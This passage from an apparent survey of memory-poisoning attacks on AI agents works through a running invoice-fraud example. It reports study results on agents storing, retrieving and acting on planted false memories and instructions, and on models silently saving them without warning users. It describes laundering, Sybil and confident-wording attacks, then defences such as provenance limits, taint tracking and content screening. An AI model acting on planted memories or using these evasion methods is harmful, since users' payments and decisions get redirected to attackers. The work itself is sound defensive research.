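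Plausible false facts, the class closest to the Harlow email, succeeded overall in 27% of cases on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from their design. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. The features that help Hermes remember useful things also expose it to attack. The exact rates may not carry over to other models, and many test cases supplied the attack as labelled outside text instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

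The share of false memories stored also depends on which model writes to memory. Pulipaka and colleagues combined 700 documents with false memories and tested six models. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about a user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64%. They then had a separate model write the memories, as Mem0 does. That model saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so false content could be stored only if it appeared in the reply. The rates fell to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test of five inexpensive models as writers, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24% to 64%.

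The 99.8% success rate applies to a strong attacker, because the researchers had optimised the attack. A cruder attack, which placed the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded only 4% of the time on GPT-5.5 in the same setting.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander, et al., 2026) reports that outside content rarely makes a coding agent overwrite its memory files. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two studies tested attacks on different kinds of memory. The files in *Bad Memory* hold standing instructions for a project, which agents may guard more closely than notes about a user. The finding also comes from a brief initial exploration, for which the paper reports no success rate.

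An attacker may not need the agent's help to change such a file. Gadgil and colleagues point out that people copy instruction files from public repositories, along with any harmful lines in them. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) adds that an outsider can propose a change to a project's memory file, and the change takes effect if a developer accepts it.

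### What later sessions retrieve

A false memory is much more likely to be retrieved when the request is about the same subject. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose which memories to retrieve, it chose the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

A similarity search was less selective. It returned the five closest of 40 to 60 stored memories, however weak the match. It retrieved false memories about how an agent should act for at least 98% of requests, even unrelated ones, perhaps because many requests to an agent resemble instructions about how to work. It retrieved false memories about preferences and beliefs for at most 6% of unrelated requests, but for 34% to 44% of them when it returned 15 results.

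A system can also store a planted instruction without returning it. Graphiti keeps the original material but answers searches with the facts it has extracted. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the original material contained the planted instruction word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. This helps explain why Graphiti stored the instruction in nearly every run but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. This omission was a side effect of the design and wouldn't protect against a planted fact that fits into the graph.

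An attack is weaker when memory already holds many genuine entries, because the false entry has to compete with them. In 31 of its sequences, MemoryDojo first loaded the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, or roughly 500 messages. Four systems still saved the planted instruction to memory at least 96% of the time, and Mem0 did so 48% of the time. Retrieval fell sharply, to between 5% and 44% of later tasks. The agent followed the instruction in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta.

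Those percentages are averages over many tasks, and an attacker may need to succeed in only one. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in 5% of tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs. One large payment to 9023 by the invoice assistant would be enough for the attacker. A long history of unrelated conversations may also protect Harlow's account less than it protected the agents in this test, because in a search about that account, the planted entry competes only with other entries about Harlow.

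An attack can also weaken over time. In sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed all four areas of work, the agent followed the attacker's instruction less often in later sessions with every system except Letta. With Letta, the rate stayed at about 15%, probably because Letta loads part of its memory on every turn.

### What happens after retrieval

In the sleeper-poisoning study, when a false memory reached the model and the request was related to it, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In ordinary conversations, the false memory influenced 42% to 85% of exchanges. When the request was unrelated, the rates were at most 17% for agents and 6% for conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues think models mistake these memories for useful background, such as a user's preference or a requirement of the job.

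Across all three stages, attacks using related requests succeeded 41% to 74% of the time in conversations and 3% to 66% of the time for agents. The 3% rate was for Sonnet 4.6, which seldom stored the false memories about actions. It still acted on 60% of such memories when the researchers put them directly into its context. A model that resists the first stage can therefore be vulnerable if false content gets in another way, such as from an agent that shares its memory.

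The researchers also tested attacks on three assistants through their public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that these attacks work on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

#### Copies of the false memory

An agent that acts on a false memory can create more of them, as when the invoice assistant adds "Paid Harlow at 9023". In MemoryDojo, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the planted instruction before optimisation retrieved a later entry containing it, often alongside the original, compared with 37% to 63% after optimisation. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established practice. Deleting the first entry would leave the others in place.

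Copies can also form outside the memory. Gadgil and colleagues planted an instruction in a coding agent's memory file to add code that exposes a private security key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in six of ten first sessions. After an unrelated session, it did so in all ten, apparently because it found the same code in a file it had written earlier and used it as an example.

#### Noticing an attack without removing it

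An agent can refuse a planted instruction and still leave it in memory for the next session. Gadgil and colleagues also planted an instruction to recommend a particular credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 never recommended the card and never exposed the security key. But after three sessions, the memory file still contained the instruction about the key in every trial and the one about the card in nine of ten. In one example, Opus identified the credit card instruction as a likely attack and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't edit a user's files without permission, but a weaker model might later open the same file and obey the instruction.

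Opus was also less cautious about an instruction that looked like routine setup. In nine of ten trials, it installed an outdated software package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it didn't recognise the attack. It moved the instruction into the file that the agent loads at the start of every session, and told the user to install the package. With only ten trials for each combination, small differences between models mean little.

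Santos de Moura and Güler found a similar gap with newer models. They gave coding agents memory files that encouraged skipping security checks. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file's influence in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. Another agent, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which is separate from the final message. Even agents that identified the file as an attack sometimes still wrote insecure code.

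Models also often give the user no warning when they don't save a planted memory. In the sleeper-poisoning study, among the preference and belief cases where the model wrote nothing to memory, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 usually just answered the user's question, which would give the user no reason to distrust the document or keep it away from other agents.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

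The best count of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers described a practice they call *AI recommendation poisoning*. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to give a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance and health. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and free tools for making such buttons were already available.

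Microsoft's count of attempts shows that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not that they are succeeding. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, or whether any recommendation changed. It also says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

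Some attempts are more clearly criminal. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that distributed malicious add-ons that altered agents' memory files so the attack would persist.

The promotional requests are hard to trace because they arrive through the user's own channel. A record of the stored memory may correctly list a signed-in user as the source, although the user never read the request. The most aggressive requests insert whole passages of marketing copy, but many make no product claims and instead specify how much the assistant should trust a company as a source. If the assistant accepts this, it gives more weight to everything the company later publishes. Microsoft warns that the trust may even extend to comments that strangers post on the company's site.

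### Attacks on estimates of reliability

Asking to be trusted is the crudest way for an attacker to gain influence over a system that weighs its sources. These systems usually estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with others, and an attacker can manipulate that agreement too.

One method is to create *false identities*. If a system counts or weighs sources, one person with five email addresses can look like five sources. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It is easy wherever new identities are easy to create, as they are for email, websites and online reviews.

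Another method is to answer most questions truthfully and lie about one. The first five-source example, with its answers unchanged, shows how this works. Weighting the sources by reliability changed the answer to question 5 from the majority's "no" to the "yes" given by A and B.

Now suppose that the true answer to question 5 is "no". A and B are two accounts belonging to one attacker, who told the truth on the first four questions. C, D and E are honest, and each made two mistakes on those four. The procedure runs exactly as before, so it accepts the attacker's answer to question 5 and ends by rating A and B as always right and the honest sources as right 40% of the time. A plain majority vote would have given the true answer. The sources' answers are the same in both situations, so they can't show which one is real.

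A thief could apply this to Harlow by publishing two supplier directories that are correct for every other firm. Copying the correct entries from a public register would be easy. The copy detection described earlier looks for shared errors, but it would treat the false number they share for Harlow as true as long as the directories kept winning the vote. A thief can also do this over time by building a good record before telling the lie.

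#### A test on crowdsourcing

Fang and colleagues tested such attacks in 2021, before agents with persistent memory were common. In crowdsourcing, many workers supply values for a set of items, and a system combines the values. The researchers added fake workers to three data sets and attacked two truth discovery methods, CRH and the similar Gaussian Truth Model. Honest workers still outnumbered fake ones on every attacked item.

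In one data set, 38 workers rated the strength of an emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were fake, the attack typically moved CRH's estimates by about 10 points (the average squared error was 93.69). Fake workers who chose values at random moved the estimates much less.

The planned attack worked better because the fake workers answered much like everyone else on items where they had little chance of changing the result, which raised their weight on the remaining items. When 20% of the workers were fake, the fake workers had higher weights than the honest ones, so a low weight was no longer a sign of a bad source. In this version, the attacker could see every honest worker's values, and the attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer of them.

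The researchers also tested two defences. The first sorts the workers by the value they gave for an item, divides them into groups, and takes a weighted average within each group. It then uses the median of those averages, so a few extreme groups have little effect on the result. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. Both reduced the errors considerably. The second did better, but it requires the share of fake workers as an input, and people running a real system seldom know that figure.

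Both defences weakened as the share of fake workers grew. On a set of temperature forecasts with 30% fake workers, the median method still had a squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of nearly four degrees.

The median method can't protect Harlow's account, because a value halfway between 4417 and 9023 is meaningless. An agent can remove the most influential sources with account numbers, but the most influential source may be the only honest one.

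## Judging a claim by its origin or by its content

Before the assistant stores 9023, it can study the wording of the September email, or it can look at how the email arrived. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, argues that only the origin can anchor trust. The argument goes as follows:

1. An attacker writes the content of a false claim.
2. An attacker can make that content look credible.
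3. So an attacker can raise any trust score that depends on content alone.
4. An attacker doesn't write the provenance, because the system records it.
5. So trust has to rest on provenance.

### How well the argument holds

An attacker can write a false claim but can't make it true, so a system can sometimes catch it by checking its content. *ConfGuard* (2026) protects agents that plan machine maintenance by comparing each value with a calibrated physical model of the machine and blocking values that don't fit. This check would block an impossible temperature even if it came through a trusted channel. It would miss a false but plausible temperature, so it makes sense to also check where each value came from.

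The assistant can't use a physical model to rule out a bank account, but it could ask its own bank who holds account 9023. The answer would be evidence only because it comes from the bank and the thief couldn't write it. Checking a claim against the world therefore still depends on provenance, because the check needs a model, an instrument or a second source that the attacker doesn't control.

There is good evidence that attackers can make content look credible. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through ordinary-looking emails and calendar invitations. One example, an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, closely resembles the Harlow case. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and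 it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two styles, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. When asked to look for prompt injections, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of the others. A model trained to detect injections caught none in either style.

Still, some content checks stop many attacks. *HEAMS* (2026) ran 360 attacks from MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, against a memory system called MilaMem. Without protection, 60% of the answers followed the poisoned memory. When a language model screened memories both before storage and after retrieval, 11% did. Because the attacks came from an existing benchmark, this result is weak evidence of how well screening works against an attacker who rewrites a message until it passes.

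The claim that attackers don't control provenance is the weakest part of the argument. If a thief takes over Harlow's mailbox, the system will correctly record that the thief's emails came from Harlow's address. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a similar problem with cryptographic signatures, which prove which component wrote a memory but not that the memory is true. An attacker who hijacks a plugin with write permission can produce entries that have valid signatures and look normal, so they pass checks on both origin and appearance.

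Attackers can also reach an agent indirectly. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that false memories corrupted more responses when they arrived through tool results or other agents than when a user typed them. Developers may trust these internal channels, although the content often comes from outside.

Even a perfect record of provenance doesn't establish that a claim is true, since honest sources make mistakes. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that "trusted" in its system refers to provenance and authorisation, not factual correctness. The argument for judging a claim by its origin therefore supports a narrower but still useful conclusion, that provenance can set an upper limit on trust, because an attacker can't turn an outside email into a signed contract by rewriting it.

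### Nous: beliefs as probabilities

Singh applied this idea in a memory system called Nous. Instead of a single account number for Harlow, Nous would store a probability for each candidate, such as 95% for 4417 and 5% for 9023. When a new report arrives, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using these two quantities:

P(report | the reported value is true) = r

P(report | another value is true) = (1 − r) / (number of candidate values − 1)

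Here r is the reliability of the report. With two candidates, the likelihood ratio is r / (1 − r), as in the earlier examples. Nous also logs the supporting text and the probabilities before and after each update, so a person can see when and why a belief changed.

#### Updating needs different reliabilities

At first, this method did no better than last-write-wins, which simply keeps the newest value. On 385 questions about long conversations, the full system scored 69.6% according to a language-model judge, and the last-write-wins version scored 72.5%. On a stricter measure of word overlap, the two were within half a point of each other.

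Singh's two reasons are that the conversations contained few real contradictions and that Nous gave every report the same reliability. With equal reliabilities, a repeated or recent value becomes more probable no matter who reports it. In a small simulation with conflicting reports, Nous scored 67% with equal reliabilities and 100% when given each source's true reliability. Last-write-wins scored 74%.

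Real reports don't come with a reliability rating, so Singh had a language model estimate one from the wording. Words such as "maybe" lowered the estimate and words such as "confirmed" raised it. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about a fact, some of them false, and tested whether each method could identify the current value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

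| Situation | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value | Language model given every statement | Nous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some false reports | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| Clean change | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average of the four** | **67** | **46** | **90** | **100** |
| Confident falsehoods, hedged truths | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

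The first four situations favour Nous because Singh wrote them so that confident statements were usually true. In the last one, confident statements were false, and Nous got every answer wrong. An attacker can create this last situation at will by stating false claims confidently. When Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", the model gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims.

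#### Limiting trust by provenance

Singh's remedy combines two scores:

reliability = min(provenance, content)

The rule scores a claim's provenance by its channel and its content by its wording, then takes the lower score. Doubtful wording can therefore reduce trust in a claim, but confident wording can't raise it above the channel's limit. If outside email has a limit of 0.2, the September email gets at most 0.2 however official it sounds.

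Singh tested the rule in a simulation. Four trusted reports first established a value, and then an attacker sent false reports through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the belief.

| Memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
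| Trust limited by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh removed the provenance limit and trusted the false reports like any others, the attack again succeeded every time. The protection therefore came from the limit, not from Bayes' rule. The protection held for limits up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

The rule also blocks honest corrections. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 54% on average. It fell to 21% where there were many false reports, and to 88% where conflicts were rare. The invoice assistant would keep paying 4417 after Harlow really had changed banks.

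These results show that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how well it would protect a deployed agent. The tests were synthetic, and Singh assigned the channels' trust levels in advance instead of having the system work them out. Singh also tried Nous in a simple coding assistant and found the same pattern, but on only one software project.

### The odds behind the limit

The limit of about 0.5 follows from the odds. Suppose 4417 and 9023 are the only candidates and start out equally likely. Four independent sources, each right 90% of the time, report 4417. Each report multiplies the odds by 9, so the odds in favour of 4417 become 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1.

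A thief now sends emails giving 9023. The number needed to overturn the belief depends on the reliability that the system assigns to each email:

| Reliability of each email | Factor in favour of 9023 | Emails needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 24 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | No number is enough |

Three emails at 0.96 are enough because each multiplies the odds by 24, and 24³ = 13,824 exceeds 6,561. In Singh's simulation, a single confident report was enough, which suggests that the honest reports there carried less weight than in this example. An email at 0.55 is weak evidence, but 44 of them are enough, and the thief can send that many. Treating all emails from one author as a single report would help if the thief couldn't hide that they came from the same author.

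#### When a true report counts against the truth

At 0.2, each email giving 9023 makes 9023 four times less likely relative to 4417. The same arithmetic applies to true reports, so each email from outside the company giving 4417 divides the odds in favour of 4417 by four. Six such emails reduce the odds from 6,561:1 to about 1.6:1. A seventh reduces them to 0.4:1, and the assistant believes 9023. A thief who understood the rule could therefore redirect Harlow's payments by emailing the correct account number seven times.

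The problem is that the same score can mean two different things. Suppose a source has a long record of being wrong 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If the only options are 4417 and 9023, its claim that the answer is 4417 is evidence for 9023. But a developer who gives outside email a score of 0.2 usually means that nobody knows who wrote it. An unknown author has no stable error rate, and a thief can switch between truth and lies as needed.

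A simple repair is never to let a report count against its own claim:

likelihood ratio = the larger of 1 and r / (1 − r)

Emails at 0.2 then have a ratio of 1, so they leave the odds at 6,561 to 1 whichever number they contain. The repair wouldn't restore the honest corrections that Nous lost, because a report with a ratio of 1 can't change the odds. Those corrections need confirmation through a better channel, such as a phone call.

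The safe limit also depends on the number of candidates. In Nous's formula, a report is neutral when its reliability is 1 divided by the number of candidate values. With two candidates this is 0.5, which matches Singh's results, but with ten it is 0.1. With ten candidates and a reliability of 0.2, each false email multiplies the odds in favour of 9023 by 2.25, and 22 emails are enough to outweigh the four trusted reports. Nous adds a new candidate whenever someone reports a new value, so an attacker might create the extra candidates by sending invented account numbers. Setting an unknown channel's likelihood ratio to 1 would be safer than giving the channel a fixed reliability.

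### Laundering and taint tracking

An attacker can also get around the limit by sending a false claim through a source that the agent trusts, which Singh calls *laundering*. For example, if the company's supplier database imports bank details from incoming mail, the thief's number arrives with the database's high trust level. In Singh's tests, laundering raised the attack's success rate from 0% back to 100%. The rate returned to 0% only when the claim kept the low trust level of its original source. Singh simulated keeping that trust level but didn't build a system that could do it.

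*Taint tracking* is the general method for keeping that label. It marks content from untrusted origins and carries the mark over to everything derived from it. For the September email, it would work like this:

1. *Mark the input.* The system marks the email as untrusted because it arrived from outside the company.
2. *Carry the mark over.* When a model extracts 9023 or summarises the email, the system marks the result too. If a result has several inputs, it gets the lowest trust level among them.
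3. *Store the mark.* The system saves the mark with the memory and restores it when it retrieves the memory in October.
4. *Check before acting.* The payment tool refuses an account number with the mark, or asks the user first.
5. *Remove the mark only on good authority.* If Harlow confirms the number by phone, the user can approve it.

*ClawMMU* (2026), which applies the rule about the lowest trust level to agent memory, traces the rule to a computer security policy from 1977. The policy deals well with laundering because it only requires keeping track of where a claim came from, not recognising that the claim is false.

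#### CaMeL

CaMeL, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, uses taint tracking to protect agents from prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

- The *planner* sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
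- The *reader* sees the email and extracts the address. It can't use tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
- The *interpreter* runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call.

Willison proposed the division between planner and reader in 2023, but it doesn't protect the values the reader extracts. An attacker could still make the reader return a false address, and the planner's program would send the reminder there. CaMeL treats the address as untrusted because it comes from an untrusted email, so the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve the address.

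A request to pay Harlow would work the same way. The planner writes a program that reads the invoice and makes a payment. If the account number comes from an outside email, it is still marked as external when it reaches the payment tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule, which forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. The system checks some rules before the program starts, so it can reject an unsafe plan before the agent uses any tools.

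*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states that this kind of tracking prevents changes to untrusted data from affecting any value that still counts as trusted. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If someone marks the supplier database as trusted without noticing that it imports outside emails, the system will let 9023 through.

CaMeL also makes agents less flexible. It completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents exposed to prompt injections, according to *ConfGuard*. Jiang and colleagues cite a later benchmark of changing tasks on which CaMeL completed none. A planner that never sees what the agent reads can struggle when the next step depends on that content. Willison points out that users must write and maintain the rules, and may start to approve everything if they are asked for approval too often.

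#### Keeping the label in memory

CaMeL tracks values while a program runs, but a persistent memory has to keep the labels on those values for months. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores each memory with a signature, a trust level and links to the memories that influenced it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that shows how strong the influence was. A new memory gets the lowest trust level among the memories whose links to it have a weight above a threshold.

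Ouyang and Hou show why signatures alone aren't enough. When an agent summarizes a malicious web page, it signs the summary itself, so the signature is valid. In tests with three kinds of scripted attack, signatures stopped only the one in which an unknown writer added the memory, while MemLineage stopped all three. In a separate test of six banking attacks on an agent deliberately set up to be vulnerable, all six succeeded against signatures and none succeeded against MemLineage.

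The threshold can cause MemLineage to lose an untrusted label. If the first link in a chain has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 30% lower, the fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would ignore the fifth link and lose the label. MemLineage treats a new memory as trusted if no link passes the threshold, so an attacker could try to manipulate the model that scores the links into giving them low weights. Counting every retrieved memory as an influence avoids this risk but marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

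A similar choice is whether to mark whole sessions or individual memories as untrusted. *AgentKernel* (2026) explains that marking a whole session as soon as it includes one untrusted web page misses nothing, but makes most of the session's memories unusable. Marking individual memories is more practical, but it fails if the system misidentifies which text a memory came from.

Labels can also get lost between agents. If the purchasing agent sends the instruction "Please pay Harlow at 9023", nothing shows that the number came from an outside email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses this by sending such values separately from the instruction, with their labels attached. The receiving agent can then apply the same rules to 9023 that it would apply if it had read the email itself.

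When a payment tool rejects a number, MemLineage can let the agent continue by substituting one from an approved source, such as a trusted bill. For Harlow, the agent might pay account 4417 instead of 9023. This would be right if a thief wrote the email but wrong if Harlow had changed banks, so MemLineage's option of asking the user seems better for changes of account.

PerMIT relies on confirmation throughout. Its main model sees only a reference to an untrusted memory until a person or a checking model approves the exact content. Jiang and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that a person or checking model approved for that tool. In tests with memories that attackers planted in one session and triggered in another, no attack succeeded with the checking models they recommend. The proof doesn't cover whether an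 approval is correct. Approvals also remain valid for later calls to the same tool, so a user who approves 9023 for Harlow has also approved it for payments to other suppliers.

### Defences that examine content

Taint tracking treats the September email the same way whether it is honest or fraudulent. Defences that examine content try to tell honest messages from fraudulent ones, so that the agent can use more of the honest ones. None of the content-based defences described here relies on wording alone.

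#### AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry to protect agents from GhostWriter. It screens information before the agent saves it and can screen it again after retrieval. They tested three policies for saving:

- The *basic* policy asks a language model whether the information is likely to be useful.
- The *scoring* policy has the model rate the information's source, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and then applies a formula.
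- The *strict* policy uses a list of seven questions, including whether the information could cause harm, whether it contradicts other memories, and whether anyone can verify it. It rejects anything with a high potential for harm. A second model then looks for signs that the information manipulated the first one.

The scoring policy has a gap that matters for account numbers. It saves information if both of these conditions hold:

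0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trustworthiness > 0.4

type × (1 − source) < 0.6

The value for type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Suppose the model classes "Harlow's account ends in 9023" as an essential fact from an unknown and untrustworthy source. Usefulness is then 1 and the other three values are 0. The first expression is 0.6 and the second is 0, so the policy saves the number. The policy can stop suspicious instructions, but it will save any false fact that seems useful enough.

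The test results fit this weakness. Torres and colleagues tested the policies on the attacks that were hardest to detect, which stated false facts or made polite requests. The basic policy let through almost all of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scoring policy still let through at least 70% with the first two models and did little better than the basic policy with DeepSeek. The strict policy let through an average of 15% across these three models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

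The check after retrieval removes memories that are irrelevant, contain commands, contradict trusted information, or come from untrusted sources and can't be verified. With this check and the strict policy, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour, or 20% with Llama.

This protection had little effect on ordinary work. Torres and colleagues simulated a week of office emails and meetings, including changes such as extended deadlines, and then tested the agents on questions and tasks. For A-MEM, the similarity between the agents' answers and the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' ability to choose the right tool hardly changed. But an extended deadline is less sensitive than a new bank account. The strict policy gives a low score to anything that could redirect an agent's actions, so it would give Harlow's honest email a low score,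 just as it would a thief's.

The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew about it could send messages to a copy until one passed. Torres and colleagues also say they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

#### A-MemGuard

AM-Sentry mainly judges memories one at a time. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with one another, because a harmful memory may look reasonable by itself. For example, "Always prioritize urgent-looking emails" sounds sensible, but it would lead the agent to prioritize a fraudulent email marked urgent.

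When the agent receives a request, A-MemGuard retrieves several related memories, normally four. A language model works out separately what each memory implies for the request, and the system discards memories that lead to different reasoning from the rest. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", and the agent has to reconsider if it later makes a similar plan.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, but this figure describes the best results at an early stage of the attack. On an agent that answers questions about health records, the attack success rate at retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The success rate in the final task fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. The improvement was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where in one case the success rate in the final task fell only from 48%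 to 43%.

The method assumes that most retrieved memories are honest. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) explains that an attacker can defeat it by adding many false memories that agree with one another, so the honest ones become the exception. Components of A-MemGuard also admitted false claims in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark when the claims were reworded or appeared to come from an authoritative source.

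A-MemGuard can also reject harmless memories. In *MAFIA*'s (2026) tests on medical records, it flagged 72% to 81% of the false memories that the agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the harmless ones.

Torres and colleagues argue that comparing lines of reasoning doesn't work for memories of plain facts. "Harlow's account ends in 9023" involves no reasoning, so the comparison can only favor the number that appears most often. If the assistant retrieves the January contract and three notes of past payments, all four list 4417, and the new number, 9023, looks wrong, even though the notes only repeat the contract.

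## Calibrating trust in a source over time

A limit based on provenance caps trust in every outside email at the same level, although some senders have sent correct invoices for years and others are strangers. An assistant that records which claims turned out to be true can score each source separately. It will use these scores in Bayes' rule and in deciding when to phone someone, so their values have to be accurate.

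A trust score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the source is right. About 80% of the claims that the assistant scores at 0.8 should be true. Scores can rank sources correctly without being calibrated. Suppose three suppliers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and the assistant scores them at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. These scores are in the right order but far too high. With two candidate accounts, the assistant would give a report from the least reliable supplier a likelihood ratio of 9 when it should be 1.5. Scoring all three suppliers at 0.7 would be calibrated if they made equal numbers of claims, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose between them.

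### Turning a record into a score

The simplest score is the share of checked claims that were true. It gives a perfect 1 to a source that has made one correct claim, which is far too generous. A *Beta distribution* avoids this by spreading probability over every rate of accuracy that the source might have. If all rates are equally likely at the start, its average is the running score from the five-source example, with checked claims in place of agreements:

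average = (claims that were right + 1) / (claims checked + 2)

A source with no record gets 0.5, and the average approaches the observed share as claims accumulate. The *Wilson lower bound* is more cautious. It is roughly the lowest rate of accuracy that is still compatible with the record:

lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of claims that were right, n is the number of claims, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% range.

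| Record | Share right | Beta average | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 9 right of 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 90 right of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 900 right of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The lower bound suits decisions about whether to act without a check, because a source can't score high on a short record. Even a source that never errs needs 35 checked claims to reach 0.9. But the bound deliberately underestimates reliability, so it shouldn't be used in Bayes' rule. A source whose only checked claim was correct would enter the calculation at 0.21, and with two candidate accounts, its next report would make the account it supports less likely, the same problem as in the previous section. The Beta average is a better input for Bayes' rule.

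### Old records and mixed records

Both formulas assume that a source's accuracy stays the same. Suppose Harlow has been right 90 times out of 100, and then new billing software starts printing a wrong account number on every invoice. The Beta average would take 81 more wrong claims to fall below 0.5.

*Decay* prevents this by shrinking the old counts. If the assistant keeps 90% of each count whenever a new claim arrives, a long record of 90% accuracy settles at about nine right and one wrong. Six wrong claims in a row then bring the average below 0.5. But the assistant effectively remembers only ten claims, so even a perfect source can't score above 0.92. Slower decay raises that limit, but the score then takes longer to fall when a source becomes unreliable.

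Counts can also decay over time, so that the score of a source that stops making claims drifts back to the neutral 0.5. Otherwise, an address unused for two years would keep its old score, even if someone else now controls it. But decay also clears bad records, so a thief whose address has a bad score could wait for it to recover. Making the count of errors decay more slowly than the count of correct claims lengthens that wait.

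Separate scores for each subject keep the purchasing agent's record on delivery dates from earning it trust on bank accounts. If it has been right about 95 of 96 dates but only one of four accounts, its combined average is 0.95, while its separate scores are 0.98 and 0.33. Because there is little evidence on a new subject, a system could base the starting score on the source's overall record. This would help an honest source but would also give a dishonest one a head start.

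### Trusting sources that agree with you

The assistant can rarely check a claim, so it may end up judging sources by whether they agree with what it already believes. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) calls this expectation-based updating and contrasts it with outcome-based updating, which compares claims with known results. Expectation-based updating often seems reasonable. For example, someone who doubts that vaccines cause autism will trust an acquaintance less after the acquaintance says they do. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch suggests that people revise their trust in roughly this way.

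Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann set out a simple model for calibrating trust in a source in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, like a coin toss. Trust is the probability that the source is reliable. A source trusted at 0.8 has a 90% chance of giving a correct answer, because even an unreliable source is right half the time.

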